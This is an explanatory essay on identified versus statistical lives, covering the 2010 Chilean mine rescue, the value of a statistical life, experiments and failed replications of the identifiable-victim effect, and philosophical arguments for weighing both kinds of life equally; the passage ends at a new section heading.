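# Identified and Statistical Lives: How AI Systems Weigh Them and Whether They Should Treat Them Alike

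## What identified and statistical lives are

An identified life is a particular person known to face a high risk of serious harm. A statistical life is one expected death among people who each face a small risk, where nobody can say who will die. The distinction comes from the economics of safety. Psychologists, lawyers and philosophers took it up because people often do more for one person in visible danger than for a larger number who cannot be identified. A mining accident in Chile is a common example.

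On 5 August 2010, Chile's San José copper and gold mine caved in and trapped 33 men about 700 metres below ground. Drillers reached them with a narrow borehole after 17 days, and on 13 October rescuers winched them up one at a time in a purpose-built capsule. More than 1,000 journalists from 40 countries covered the rescue from the site. President Sebastián Piñera put the cost at $10 million to $20 million and said that "every peso was well spent." *Chile's Mine Rescue* (Epatko, 2010) reported that private donors would cover a third of the cost, while the government and the state copper company, Codelco, paid the rest.

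An ordinary safety measure, a complete emergency ladder, might have made the rescue unnecessary. Hours after the collapse, the men started up a ladder in a ventilation shaft and found that it ended a third of the way to the surface. According to the mining minister, the shaft stayed clear for 48 hours, long enough for the men to climb out had the ladder been complete. GlobalPost's *Poor safety standards led to Chilean mine disaster* (2010) reported that Sernageomin, the state mining regulator, had closed the mine in 2007 after a worker's death and ordered the owners to make basic safety improvements, including the ladder. The mine reopened within a year without the improvements.

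The missing length of ladder would almost certainly have cost far less than $10 million. But the owners would have paid for the ladder, while the state paid for much of the rescue, so the case is not a clean test of any one decision-maker's preferences. It does illustrate the two terms. In 2007 nobody could have known who would need the ladder, so its future users were statistical lives. By late August 2010 people around the world knew their names, and they had become identified lives. Meanwhile, people kept dying in Chilean mines one or two at a time. Sernageomin recorded an average of 34 deaths a year between 2000 and 2010, roughly the number of people on the San José shift.

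The American economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with the essay's best-known passage. Schelling imagines a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and predicts that "the post office will be swamped with nickels and dimes". He then imagines a report that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and slightly more people will die of preventable causes. He expects few readers to weep or reach for their chequebooks.

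Psychologists now call this the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more help to an identified victim than to unidentified victims with the same need. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) describes the pattern slightly more broadly, including groups as well as single people, and avoiding harm as well as giving help. It also describes the neglected people as not identified "as yet", which fits the miners well.

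### Four things that usually come together

Schelling's girl differs from the hospital patients in several ways. Donors know who she is. Her risk is concentrated, meaning that she faces a large chance of harm while each patient faces a small one. She is described in detail, with her age, her hair colour and a mention of Christmas. She is also one person, while the patients are many. Any of these differences might explain the donations, so it helps to compare cases that differ in only one of them.

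| What varies | One version | The other version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing who the victim is | Rescuers hear tapping behind a rockfall, and the shift log gives the man's name | They hear the same tapping, but the log has burned and nobody knows whose it is | One man, certain to die without help; no personal story |
| Concentration of risk | One unnamed man will certainly die unless someone repairs his breathing set | A hundred unnamed men each run a 1-in-100 risk until someone repairs the ventilation | One expected death; no names, no stories |
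| Vivid personal detail | A newspaper prints a trapped man's name | It prints his name, his photograph and a letter from his daughter | The same man and the same danger |
| Number of victims | One named man sits in a sealed chamber | Eight named men sit in it | The same risk and the same amount of detail for each man |

A name is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a life identified. The nameless man behind the rockfall is an identified life because he faces certain death and his tapping singles him out. A mining company has the names of all its workers on the payroll, but the deaths it expects from next year's accidents are statistical because the payroll does not show who will die.

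Some cases fall in between. Suppose that one of 33 miners has drunk from a contaminated flask and will die without an antidote, but nobody, including him, can tell who it was. The risk in fact falls entirely on one person, but on the available evidence each miner has a 1-in-33 chance of being him. Whether the risk counts as concentrated depends on whether one goes by the facts or by what anyone knows, and some of the disagreement about the moral weight of concentrated risk is about which of these to use.

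Jenni and Loewenstein proposed a somewhat different set of four possible causes: vividness, certainty, the share of a "reference group" at risk, and whether the decision comes before or after the event that creates the danger. The reference group is the set of people one counts the victims as part of. If 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, they are 120 out of the millions who fly. Once a plane has crashed and killed all 120 people aboard, they are 120 out of 120. On this view, identified victims are at one end of a continuum and small risks to a whole population are at the other.

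But people can often choose whichever reference group suits them. Jenni and Loewenstein compare a disease that kills everyone in the tenth of a population susceptible to it with one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible. The death toll is the same, and Jenni and Loewenstein see little reason to treat the two diseases differently. Not everyone accepted that the size of the group could explain the whole effect. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) thought this explanation conflicted with Schelling's intuition that identified victims stir the emotions in some special way.

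Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, also describe a continuum, but theirs is based on how much people know about each person's risk. They model survival as a two-stage lottery in which the first draw sets each person's risk and the second determines whether that person lives. Until anyone knows the result of the first draw, everyone's risk looks the same and the lives are statistical. Once people know the result, and the risks are very unequal, the lives at risk are identified. At San José, the collapse was the first draw and the drilling was the second.

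### The value of a statistical life

Governments that regulate air pollution or road safety have to compare costs in dollars with small changes in many people's chances of dying. For this they use the value of a statistical life: the sum that people would together pay for small risk reductions that prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the standard illustration in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Each of 100,000 people would pay, on average, $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying in the coming year. Across the group that removes one expected death, and the group would pay

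100,000 × $100 = $10 million.

Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk also gives $10 million ($100 ÷ 0.00001). The agency recommends using $7.4 million in 2006 dollars for its own analyses, whatever the age or income of the people affected. It warns that this number is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and it has proposed dropping the term because it sounds like a price on an individual's life.

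*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the concept to a dispute between the US Air Force and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised it. In 1950 RAND recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes in a first strike on the Soviet Union. Its model gave no weight to the crews' lives, which infuriated the Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots. RAND's economists then looked for a way to value lives in dollars. In 1963 Jack Carlson, a student of Schelling's, tried to infer a value from the Air Force's own spending. He calculated that an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber implied a value of at least $1.17 million to $9 million per life.

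Carlson had mostly asked what the authorities would pay to save a pilot, but Schelling asked what safety was worth to "the people who may die". That made the problem manageable, because hardly anyone will name a price for their own life, but people trade money against small risks all the time, such as when they take a dangerous job for higher pay or buy a smoke detector.

It also limited where the number applies. Hammitt and Treich stress that the method fits only when changes in risk are small and similar across the people affected. A simplified version of their model shows why. Take someone with wealth *w* who would otherwise be sure to survive, is indifferent to gambles over money, and gets nothing from money after death. To accept an added risk of death *x*, this person needs compensation *C* such that (1 − *x*)(*w* + *C*) = *w*, which gives

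*C* = *xw* / (1 − *x*).

Compensating the person for a 1% risk of death takes about 1% of their wealth. A 50% risk takes a sum equal to all their wealth, a 90% risk takes nine times that, and no sum is enough for certain death. The total compensation therefore depends on how a given amount of risk is distributed. If two such people, each with wealth *w*, both bear a 25% risk, they need two-thirds of *w* between them. If one bears a 50% risk and the other bears none, the total rises to *w*, although the expected number of deaths is one half in both cases.

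In 1978, the philosopher John Broome gave an extreme example, a construction project that will kill one worker. While nobody knows which worker will die, the project may pass a cost-benefit test. Once he is identified, he can demand infinite compensation and the project fails, though only people's knowledge has changed. Hammitt and Treich reply that adding up compensation is not the same as adding up welfare. In their example, the information doesn't change average expected welfare.

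The Chilean rescue cost $10 million to $20 million, or about $300,000 to $600,000 for each of the 33 men, a small fraction of the American figure. Chileans are poorer than Americans and would presumably pay less for safety, and nobody could be sure in August that the drilling would work. Even so, the scandal at San José was the missing escape ladder, and the rescue looks like poor evidence that people waste money on identified victims.

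### One trapped miner or ten thousand at work

For a cleaner comparison, suppose that a mining authority can spend $10 million on only one of two things. It can drill for a trapped miner, which would raise his chance of survival from 0 to 0.9. Or it can install equipment that would cut the risk of death by 3 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 miners.

| | Rescue | Safety equipment |
|---|---|---|
| People who benefit | 1 | 10,000 |
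| Gain in each person's chance of survival | 0.9 | 0.0003 |
| Expected lives saved | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3 |
| Cost per expected life saved | about $11.1 million | about $3.3 million |

The equipment saves three and a third times as many expected lives as the rescue. Anyone who chooses the rescue solely because of the lives at stake must therefore give the trapped man's life at least three and a third times as much weight as each of the others.

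The rescue is not certain to work, because the drilling fails one time in ten. If the miners' risks are independent of each other, the chance that the equipment saves nobody is 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5%. Real mine accidents often kill several people together, which would raise that figure. The rescue's result is more visible, since everyone can see afterwards whether the man came out, but nobody can identify the three or so miners who would have died without the equipment.

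At the rate in the EPA's illustration, each of the 10,000 miners would pay $3,000 for this much extra safety, a total of $30 million for equipment that costs $10 million. At the same rate, the rescue is worth $9 million, slightly less than it costs. But raising the trapped man's chance of survival from 0 to 0.9 is very different from a small change in risk, and he would presumably pay everything he had.

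Philosophers distinguish between judging an option *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, and judging it *ex post*, by how people fare afterwards. Ex ante, the trapped miner stands to gain 0.9 of a life and no other miner stands to gain more than 0.0003, so his stake is at least 3,000 times as large as anyone else's. Ex post, if the authority drills, about three miners whom the equipment would have saved will probably die, and each of them loses as much as the trapped man would have lost. The arithmetic is the same from both viewpoints. Economists and psychologists sometimes use the terms for timing instead, so that a decision made after a cave-in but before anyone has died counts as ex post.

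### Measuring the effect in people and in language models

Researchers usually report the results of donor experiments as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual responses vary). If people who read about a named child give $2.40 on average, people who read about unnamed children give $2.00, and the standard deviation is $2.00, then *d* is 0.40 ÷ 2.00 = 0.2. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With bell-shaped data, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random member of the more generous group gives more than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

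*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) looked for the same effect in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. If it is given the opening of a charity appeal, it is likely to continue the appeal. Instruction tuning is further training that turns the base model into an assistant that answers requests, often using human ratings of its replies. If a base model and its tuned version respond differently to the same named victim, the tuning is probably the reason.

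In step-by-step prompting, the user tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, without changing the model itself. For the $10 million choice, the model might write out the multiplication of 10,000 by 0.0003 before it recommends the drill or the equipment.

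## The identifiable-victim effect in people

For nearly thirty years after Schelling's essay, economists and lawyers discussed the preference for identified victims mostly without testing it. Jenni and Loewenstein believed that their two 1997 studies were the first to examine it systematically. Over the next decade, experiments with real donations seemed to confirm the effect, and charities began building appeals around one child. Since then, much larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect.

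### Testing the four causes

Jenni and Loewenstein had a psychological reason to expect each of their four causes to matter. Vivid details, such as a photograph or an interview with a tearful parent, tend to influence people more than statistics do. People also dislike a certain loss more than an uncertain one with the same expected value. Most would rather take a 50:50 chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for sure, so ten certain deaths may seem worse than a risk expected to kill ten people. People worry more about a risk that threatens a large share of some group. Finally, they tend to blame anyone who refuses to help after an accident, but few blame an official for failing to fund prevention.

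Because these features usually come together, Jenni and Loewenstein wrote a pair of scenarios for each cause that varied that cause and tried to hold the other three constant. In their first study, 86 people rated how important it was for the government to deal with each risk. Other questions separated the two scenarios in each pair, so the contrast was hard to spot.

| Possible cause | Version expected to seem more important | Comparison version | Expected version rated higher | Comparison rated higher | Equal ratings |
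|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid detail | A young secretary, hurt in a crash on her way to see her parents | An injured person with no description | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | Ten deaths that will follow from contaminated yogurt | 1,000 yogurt buyers, each with a 1% chance of a fatal allergy | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Share of the group saved | All 25 people who die each year at one road interchange | 25 of the 50,000 people who die each year on US roads | 44 | 13 | 29 |
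| Timing | Someone already exposed to a deadly pesticide | Someone about to be exposed to it | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Another 41 people saw both options in each pair together and chose between them. If a preference appears in separate ratings and disappears in a direct comparison, people probably do not endorse it once they notice it. The preference for preventing certain deaths disappeared, with 11 people favouring it and 8 favouring the alternative. The preference for saving a whole group remained, with 21 people choosing the interchange, 3 choosing the national programme and 17 calling them equal.

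The second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, was a stronger test of vividness. Participants read a news story about someone trapped in a collapsed parking garage after an earthquake. Some versions mentioned only "a man" or "a woman", while others gave the victim's name, age and job and quoted relatives, with or without a photograph. The added details did not make participants more willing to close a busy highway to protect the victim. Participants said they cared least about the victims whose photographs they saw, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

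The share of the group that would be saved mattered again, though less clearly. Participants gave a pedestrian overpass higher priority when they read that it would prevent 2 of the 4 deaths at an intersection than when the same two deaths were described as 2 of 1,700 across Pennsylvania. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, since chance alone would produce one that large slightly more than 5% of the time.

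Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that proportions might explain the whole effect, and that "percentage of reference group saved effect" would be a more accurate name. But they also noted that a project that ends all deaths at one interchange may sound more effective, or more believable, than a national programme that saves exactly 25 people out of 50,000. Someone who doubted the national figure would have good reason to choose the interchange project even if they valued every life equally.

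Another test combined all four features. Participants imagined running a hospital and turning down either an experimental treatment for a child with lead poisoning or a lead-screening programme for the whole community. Each had a 0.1% chance of saving a life, and in each case a child then died. Participants felt more responsible for the death of the child in the hospital, by about 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale. This was the clearest sign of an identifiable-victim effect in the two studies, but it measured guilt about a death, which may or may not affect how much people would spend to save a life.

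### Victims about whom donors know nothing

If people also respond to identification when the reference group stays the same, proportions cannot be the whole explanation. Small and Loewenstein tested this in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. Because a name or a face might attract sympathy by itself, they varied only whether the victim had already been chosen.

In a laboratory experiment, each student received $10 in tokens and drew a card that determined whether they kept or lost them, with half in each group. Each student who kept the tokens could then share them with one who had lost theirs, identified only by a number. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. No one learned who their partner was. Students who drew first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew later (*d* ≈ 0.6). Nearly the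 same share of each group gave something (85% and 81%), so drawing first seems to have made givers more generous without leading many more students to give.

The field version involved Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes with families in need. Small and Loewenstein paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter asking them to donate some of it to the charity. The letter described four families without naming them. One version said the charity had already chosen the neediest family, and the other said it would choose later. Participants never found out which family it was. They gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a *d* of about 0.26. The share who gave nothing was 31% in the first case and 43% in the second.

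Of all the donor experiments, these come closest to isolating the effect of identification. Neither pity for a particular face nor the size of the group can explain the results, since one family out of four would get the house either way. But the laboratory study was small, and the field result was barely significant at the 5% level.

### Rokia and the lesson that backfired

The best-known experiment identified the victim in much more detail. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey and gave them an appeal from Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her picture. Others read that food shortages affected three million children in Malawi and that 11 million people in Ethiopia needed immediate help. Those who read about Rokia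 gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17, an effect size (*d*) of nearly 0.9.

Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics. It gave the example of "Baby Jessica", Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000. The lesson did not lead participants to give more to the statistical victims, as it might have if they regarded their preference as a mistake.

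| | Gift to Rokia | Gift to statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| With the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people's giving consistent by halving what they gave to Rokia. Small and colleagues concluded that "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness." They did not claim that $2.83 was too much or $1.17 too little, since no one can say what the right gift is. They also suggested that giving too much of the money to one appealing victim might still be better than having people give less in total, as they would if identifying a victim had no effect on them.

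Participants may have taken the lesson as a hint to give Rokia less. So another 99 people read one of two versions, which said either that people react more strongly to individuals or that they react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference.

A third experiment replaced the lesson with a reminder of the other victims. People who saw Rokia's story alone gave $2.38, but those who saw it together with the statistics gave only $1.43, not much more than the $1.14 from people who saw statistics alone. In a fourth, participants answered questions before they saw the appeal. Those who had described their feelings about words such as "baby" gave Rokia $2.34, and those who had done arithmetic problems gave her significantly less. Neither task changed gifts to the statistical victims.

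Small and colleagues took this as evidence that Rokia's story provokes sympathy, that deliberate thought weakens its influence, and that statistics provoke little sympathy. Their measurements of feeling only partly support this. In the experiment with the lesson, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. The correlation between feelings and donations was highest among those who read about Rokia without the lesson (.55, against .33 to .39 in the other three groups), but with about 30 people in each group, this is only suggestive.

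The two appeals also differed in much more than identification. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out that Rokia's appeal had a picture, told a story, explained how the money would help and concerned only a child. The statistical appeal had no picture, listed facts about populations that included adults and did not say what a donation would do. Part of the gap in donations may therefore be due to Rokia's appeal being a better advertisement, rather than to identification.

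### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The identified victim effect*, separated the effect of identifying victims from the effect of their number. In one experiment, just over a hundred students at the Hebrew University read about either one or eight sick children who needed an expensive drug to survive. Half of the students also saw names, ages and photographs. Those details raised what students would give to a single child but had essentially no effect on what they would give to the eight. Students reported the most distress when they read about one identified child, which Kogut and Ritov took as a sign that emotion was a major source of the effect.

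The singularity effect is the finding that identification raises help for one victim but not for a group. Compassion fade is the broader claim that feeling or help declines as the number of victims grows. Hart and colleagues describe research in which people gave less to two children than to one, with both hypothetical and real money, though the drop was smaller when the two were related. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people can picture one person and attend closely to them, which produces the feeling that leads people to help. People faced with millions in need may also feel overwhelmed, or think that their money would make no difference.

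Compassion fade is harder to defend than a preference for identified victims. Someone who gives more to Rokia than to strangers might say they have a special concern for people they know about. But giving less to two identified children than to one of them fails a scope test, which checks whether people value a larger benefit more, or at least no less, than a smaller one.

The preference for one over many seems to depend on separate evaluation, in which people judge each option alone. In another 2005 study, summarised by Small and colleagues, Kogut and Ritov asked some people to give to a single identified child, others to give to a group of identified children, and others to give to either or both. Among people who saw only one appeal, those shown the single child gave more than those shown the group. People who saw both appeals (joint evaluation) gave similar amounts to each, but fewer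 of them gave anything, and their average gift was lower. Like the lesson about Baby Jessica, comparison led people to treat victims more evenly and give less.

The effect sometimes reverses when researchers ask about public policy instead of donations. Hart and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who found that Americans supported welfare more strongly after seeing statistics about poverty than after a story about one poor person. Hart's earlier study found more support for climate policy among people who had read about a threat to many polar bears than among those who had read about one. A story about one person's trouble can lead an audience to hold that person responsible for it, which is less likely with a national statistic.

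### What larger studies found

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of *r* = .05 between identification and giving. For two groups of equal size, *d* is about twice *r* when *r* is small, so this correlation corresponds to a *d* of about 0.10, half the value researchers usually call small. About 53% of the time, a random person who saw an identified victim would give more than a random person who did not.

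Even that estimate may be too high. Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, note that the three studies in the set with the most statistical power found almost no effect. One had 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004. They also report a reanalysis by Maier, Wong and Feldman, who found moderate evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over null ones. Correcting for this bias lowered the estimate to *r* = .002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

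Publication bias could have produced the early results. With 30 people in each group, roughly the number in the first Rokia experiment, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed *d* is about 0.5 or more. If the true effect is 0.1, any study that size that finds a significant effect in the right direction must exaggerate it about fivefold. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group.

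Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the Rokia study. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt and classes it as failed. Identification explained .000 of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval that reached only .003. This also leaves the debiasing result in doubt, because a lesson cannot reduce a preference for Rokia if people do not have one to begin with. In the original experiment, that result depended on the high gifts from about 30 people who read about Rokia without the lesson.

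Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's comparison of one child with eight. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 2,003 Americans online, of whom they kept 1,835. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and decided how much to give towards a drug costing $500,000. Neither identification, the number of children, nor the interaction between them had a detectable effect. The average donation was around $3 in every condition.

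This experiment found no sign of compassion fade, but people did not care more about eight children than about one. The same $500,000 would save one child in some versions and eight in others, so each dollar was eight times as effective in the versions with eight, yet gifts barely changed. This pattern of giving passes the weakest scope test, which requires only that gifts not fall as the number of children rises, but few moral theories would recommend it.

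Participants who read that the children were Russian offered less than those who read about American children (*d* = 0.24) or about children with no identifying details (*d* = 0.19). Identifying a victim with a name and photograph can therefore reduce donations, because it also tells donors which group the victim belongs to.

Hart and colleagues addressed the confounds in the Rokia study. They wrote one appeal and changed only whether it concerned Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya", then combined each version with a child's photograph, a map or no picture. Their 1,085 participants said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. Neither the text nor the picture significantly affected donations, feelings, volunteering or support for government aid. A separate experiment with 924 people compared one poor mother with five, with millions, and with one mother alongside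 statistics, and also found no significant differences. Both experiments were large enough to reliably detect a correlation of .11, but could easily have missed one of .05.

### What the null results leave standing

The studies' different results might be due to their different stakes. Majumder and colleagues asked about imaginary money, and Hart and colleagues about a prize that participants would probably never win, whereas Rokia's donors gave up real dollar bills. But Kogut and Ritov found an effect in their original experiment with one child and eight, which also used hypothetical gifts.

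Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, also found no effect with real donations. Their paper was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the design before anyone knew the results. Participants chose between taking 60 pence while a poor child got 10, and taking 50 pence while the child got 50. In one study, with 1,765 people, the researchers picked the child either before or after the choice, as Small and Loewenstein had done. The generous option was chosen by 93% of participants when the child was already determined and 92% when it was not. In the other study, with 1,737 people, participants either saw the child's name, age and photograph or learned nothing about the child. Of those who saw the details, 91% chose the generous option, compared with 93% of those who did not.

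Vu and colleagues suspected a ceiling effect. When more than nine in ten people are already generous, identifying the recipient can do little to increase generosity. Giving up 10 pence to provide a child with 40 more is also an unusually good bargain, and an all-or-nothing choice cannot show whether someone would have given a little extra.

In another part of their design, some participants could not see what the child would get unless they clicked a button, and over half of them never clicked. Among participants in this condition whose interests conflicted with the child's, only about 60% took the generous option, which left more room for an effect to appear. They took it no more often for a named child than for an unnamed one (64% and 66%), but more often for a determined child than for an undetermined one (65% and 56%). Vu and colleagues had planned to test whether hiding the information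 changed the effect of determination, and found no significant change, so the gap is at most weak evidence.

The evidence against the effect is therefore stronger for stories and photographs than for determination alone. Hart et al., Majumder et al., Maier et al. and Vu et al. all looked for an advantage from personal details and found none. The evidence against Small and Loewenstein's finding about victims already chosen is mainly one large experiment with a ceiling effect. The original *d* of 0.6 is very likely too high, but there could still be a small effect. None of these studies varied the share of a group that help would save, so they do not test Jenni and Loewenstein's main finding.

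Feelings may still matter to giving. Majumder and colleagues found that people who felt more distress and sympathy offered more money, and Vu and colleagues found that empathy and a sense of responsibility predicted generous choices. The identifiable-victim effect fails at an earlier step, because a name and a photograph do not reliably produce more feeling. This may be because people who have seen many charity appeals no longer react much to another child's face.

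Charities' own results mostly agree. Hart and colleagues cite a direct-mail experiment by Lesner and Rasmussen, who found no difference between letters about an identifiable victim and letters with statistics. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, who concluded that the advantage of a single named beneficiary had not held up in field experiments or in a registered report. Across all the research on giving they reviewed, about 60% of replications agreed with the original study.

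Results from mail campaigns need careful reading because so few people reply. If featuring a named child raised the response rate from 2% to 2.4%, the charity would gain a fifth more donors. The correlation would be only about .01, which a meta-analyst would round to zero, but the charity might reasonably care about the effect.

Saeri, Slattery and Lee (2022), in *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They combined 21 systematic reviews, covering 1,339 studies and more than two million participants, and found that emphasising individual beneficiaries was among the best-supported ways to raise donations. But a review of reviews inherits any bias in the original publications, and Bekkers and colleagues warn that meta-analyses of published studies probably overstate effects. The large preregistered experiments therefore deserve more weight.

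The Amsterdam review did find support for one related technique, "unit asking", in which a charity prompts donors to think about helping one person before they decide how many to help. Thinking about one person raises more money for the whole group, which suggests that mentioning a single person can help an appeal even if a name and a photograph add little.

It is harder to know what the null results imply for public rescues, because donor experiments leave out most of the pressure of a rescue. Rokia was poor and hungry, as were many other children, and $5 would not have determined what happened to her. A trapped miner will die within days unless he is rescued, rescuers may know how to reach him, and the officials who decide whether to try can expect blame if they refuse. Jenni and Loewenstein's hospital administrators, who felt more responsible for the child in front of them, are a closer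 match, but nobody in the later studies had to make a decision like theirs.

Famous rescues are weak evidence for the identifiable-victim effect. The $700,000 donated for Jessica McClure came to about a third of a cent for each person in the United States at the time, so a small minority can raise a large fund while most people give nothing. Newspapers also report the rescues that attract money and attention. Nobody keeps a comparable list of identified people whose appeals the public ignored, so we can't tell how often identified victims receive more help.

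## The argument for giving both kinds of life equal weight

Whether people favour identified victims is one question, and whether they should is another. A mining authority with $10 million still has to choose between drilling for the trapped man and buying the safety equipment. The usual case for the equipment goes like this:

1. Other things equal, death is as bad for one person as for another.
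2. How bad a death is does not depend on whether anyone knows beforehand who will die.
3. Other things equal, it is better to prevent more deaths than fewer.
4. So the fact that a victim is identified is no reason, by itself, to save that person instead of a larger number of people who are not.

The bioethicist Dan Brock summed up most of this argument in one principle in his survey of the debate for a book edited by Cohen and colleagues. Stefánsson quotes it in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* as the "Principle of the Equal Moral Worth of All Human Lives". Brock took it to imply that saving more lives is better and that identified and statistical lives have equal value, all else equal. He allowed for other reasons to help the trapped man, but anyone who offers one must show that it is compatible with equal worth.

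Some reasons do not clearly meet that condition. The philosopher Michael Slote defends spending more on identified people because empathy responds more strongly to what is present and definite. Stefánsson objects that people also empathise more with those they love, and that some people may get no empathy from anyone. Their lives would count for nothing if empathy determined how much a life counted.

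The premise about ignorance is hard to deny. Norman Daniels, in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, contrasts Terry Q., who lies injured in a wrecked car, with whoever will be in a similar crash tomorrow. By tomorrow that person will have a name too, and their injuries will be just as bad. Daniels at first thought the preference for people like Terry Q. could have no moral force, but the arguments on both sides later convinced him that reasonable people can disagree. Broome, in *Trying to value a life*, accuses economists of a related mistake, which is to treat the certain death of an unknown person as if it were only a risk of death. But he thinks it would be wrong to reject an extremely beneficial project automatically because it will kill a known person.

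In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek rejected the premise about numbers, denying that helping more people is in itself a reason to help the larger group. One of his arguments concerns two strangers, X, who will lose his life, and Y, who will lose an arm. If Y could prevent only one of these losses, he would be allowed to save his own arm. Taurek held that what other people ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do, so they cannot be obliged to save X's life either. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, challenged that step by asking whether something about Y's position might set him apart from everyone else. One obvious difference is that the arm is his own, and a mining authority has no such excuse. Taurek's view would not help the trapped man much in any case, because it removes the reason to favour the larger group without giving any reason to favour him.

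A bigger problem is that the premises do not settle the choice in the mine. The argument above shows only that knowing who the trapped man is adds nothing to his claim. His risk is also concentrated, and contractualists, who compare people's claims one at a time, think this concentration gives him the strongest claim.

### Choosing before anyone knows who will be trapped

Imagine 10,001 miners who know that a collapse will trap one of them. They have to agree now whether to keep the $10 million for drilling or spend it on equipment for the other 10,000. If each of them is equally likely to be trapped, drilling raises each miner's chance of survival by 0.9 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.00009. The equipment raises it by about 0.0003, so every miner who wants to live should vote for the equipment. Even a miner who cares only about the worst possible outcome has no reason to prefer drilling, because he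 could die in the mine under either policy.

The vote is unanimous only if the miners run similar risks. A man who works under a bad roof would benefit equally from the drilling fund and the equipment if his own chance of being trapped were about 1 in 3,000, a little over three times the average. Above that, he would prefer the drilling fund. In a real mine, the most exposed workers might well vote against everyone else.

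William Vickrey in 1945 and John Harsanyi in 1953 used choices made in this kind of ignorance to model impartial judgement. The philosopher Brian Barry pressed a standard objection, that an imaginary choice made in ignorance has no bearing on a real one made with full knowledge. The trapped man can accept that he would have voted for the equipment and still object that no vote took place. He would have much less to complain about if the miners had actually agreed on the policy.

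In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Caspar Hare (2016), a philosopher at MIT, defends the principle behind the vote. He argues that one should do what is best in expectation for everybody, even where many moral theories advise against it. Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, gives a smaller version of Hare's main example. A runaway trolley is heading for two suitcases, each with a person inside. A third suitcase, also with a person inside, is on a footbridge above the track. Someone has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is in which. Pulling a lever would drop the third suitcase onto the track, killing the person in it and saving the other two. This would cut each person's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3, so someone who wishes all three well has a reason to pull the lever without knowing whom it will save.

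Hare supports this by dividing the act into steps that each affect one person. Suppose there is a second track with its own trolley and three suitcases full of sand. Each of three buttons moves one person to the matching place on the second track, where the suitcase on the footbridge will fall and stop the trolley. Pressing a button cuts that person's risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else. Pressing all three has the same result as the lever. If it is right to help each person, it is hard to see why helping them all would be wrong.

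Kowalczyk finds a weakness in this argument. If pressing the first button means that one will go on to press the others, the first press decides the fate of three people and is no longer just a favour to one. He replaces the buttons with a timer that offers four chances to stop. He then reasons backwards from the last chance and reaches Hare's verdict without assuming that each press is independent of the others.

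The safety vote has the same structure, since the equipment improves every miner's prospects, though it involves no killing. But Hare thinks that knowing people's identities can matter. According to Kowalczyk, Hare would allow a person who knew who was in each suitcase either to use the lever or to leave it alone. On his view, knowing the details of people's lives makes the reasons on each side harder to compare, so neither option is clearly better. The philosopher Kieran Setiya replies that the right answer would be the same if the three people were exact duplicates, or strangers one had just met. Setiya's reply seems right for the mine at least, because an official learns almost nothing about a man's life from a name in a shift log.

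### The sealed envelope

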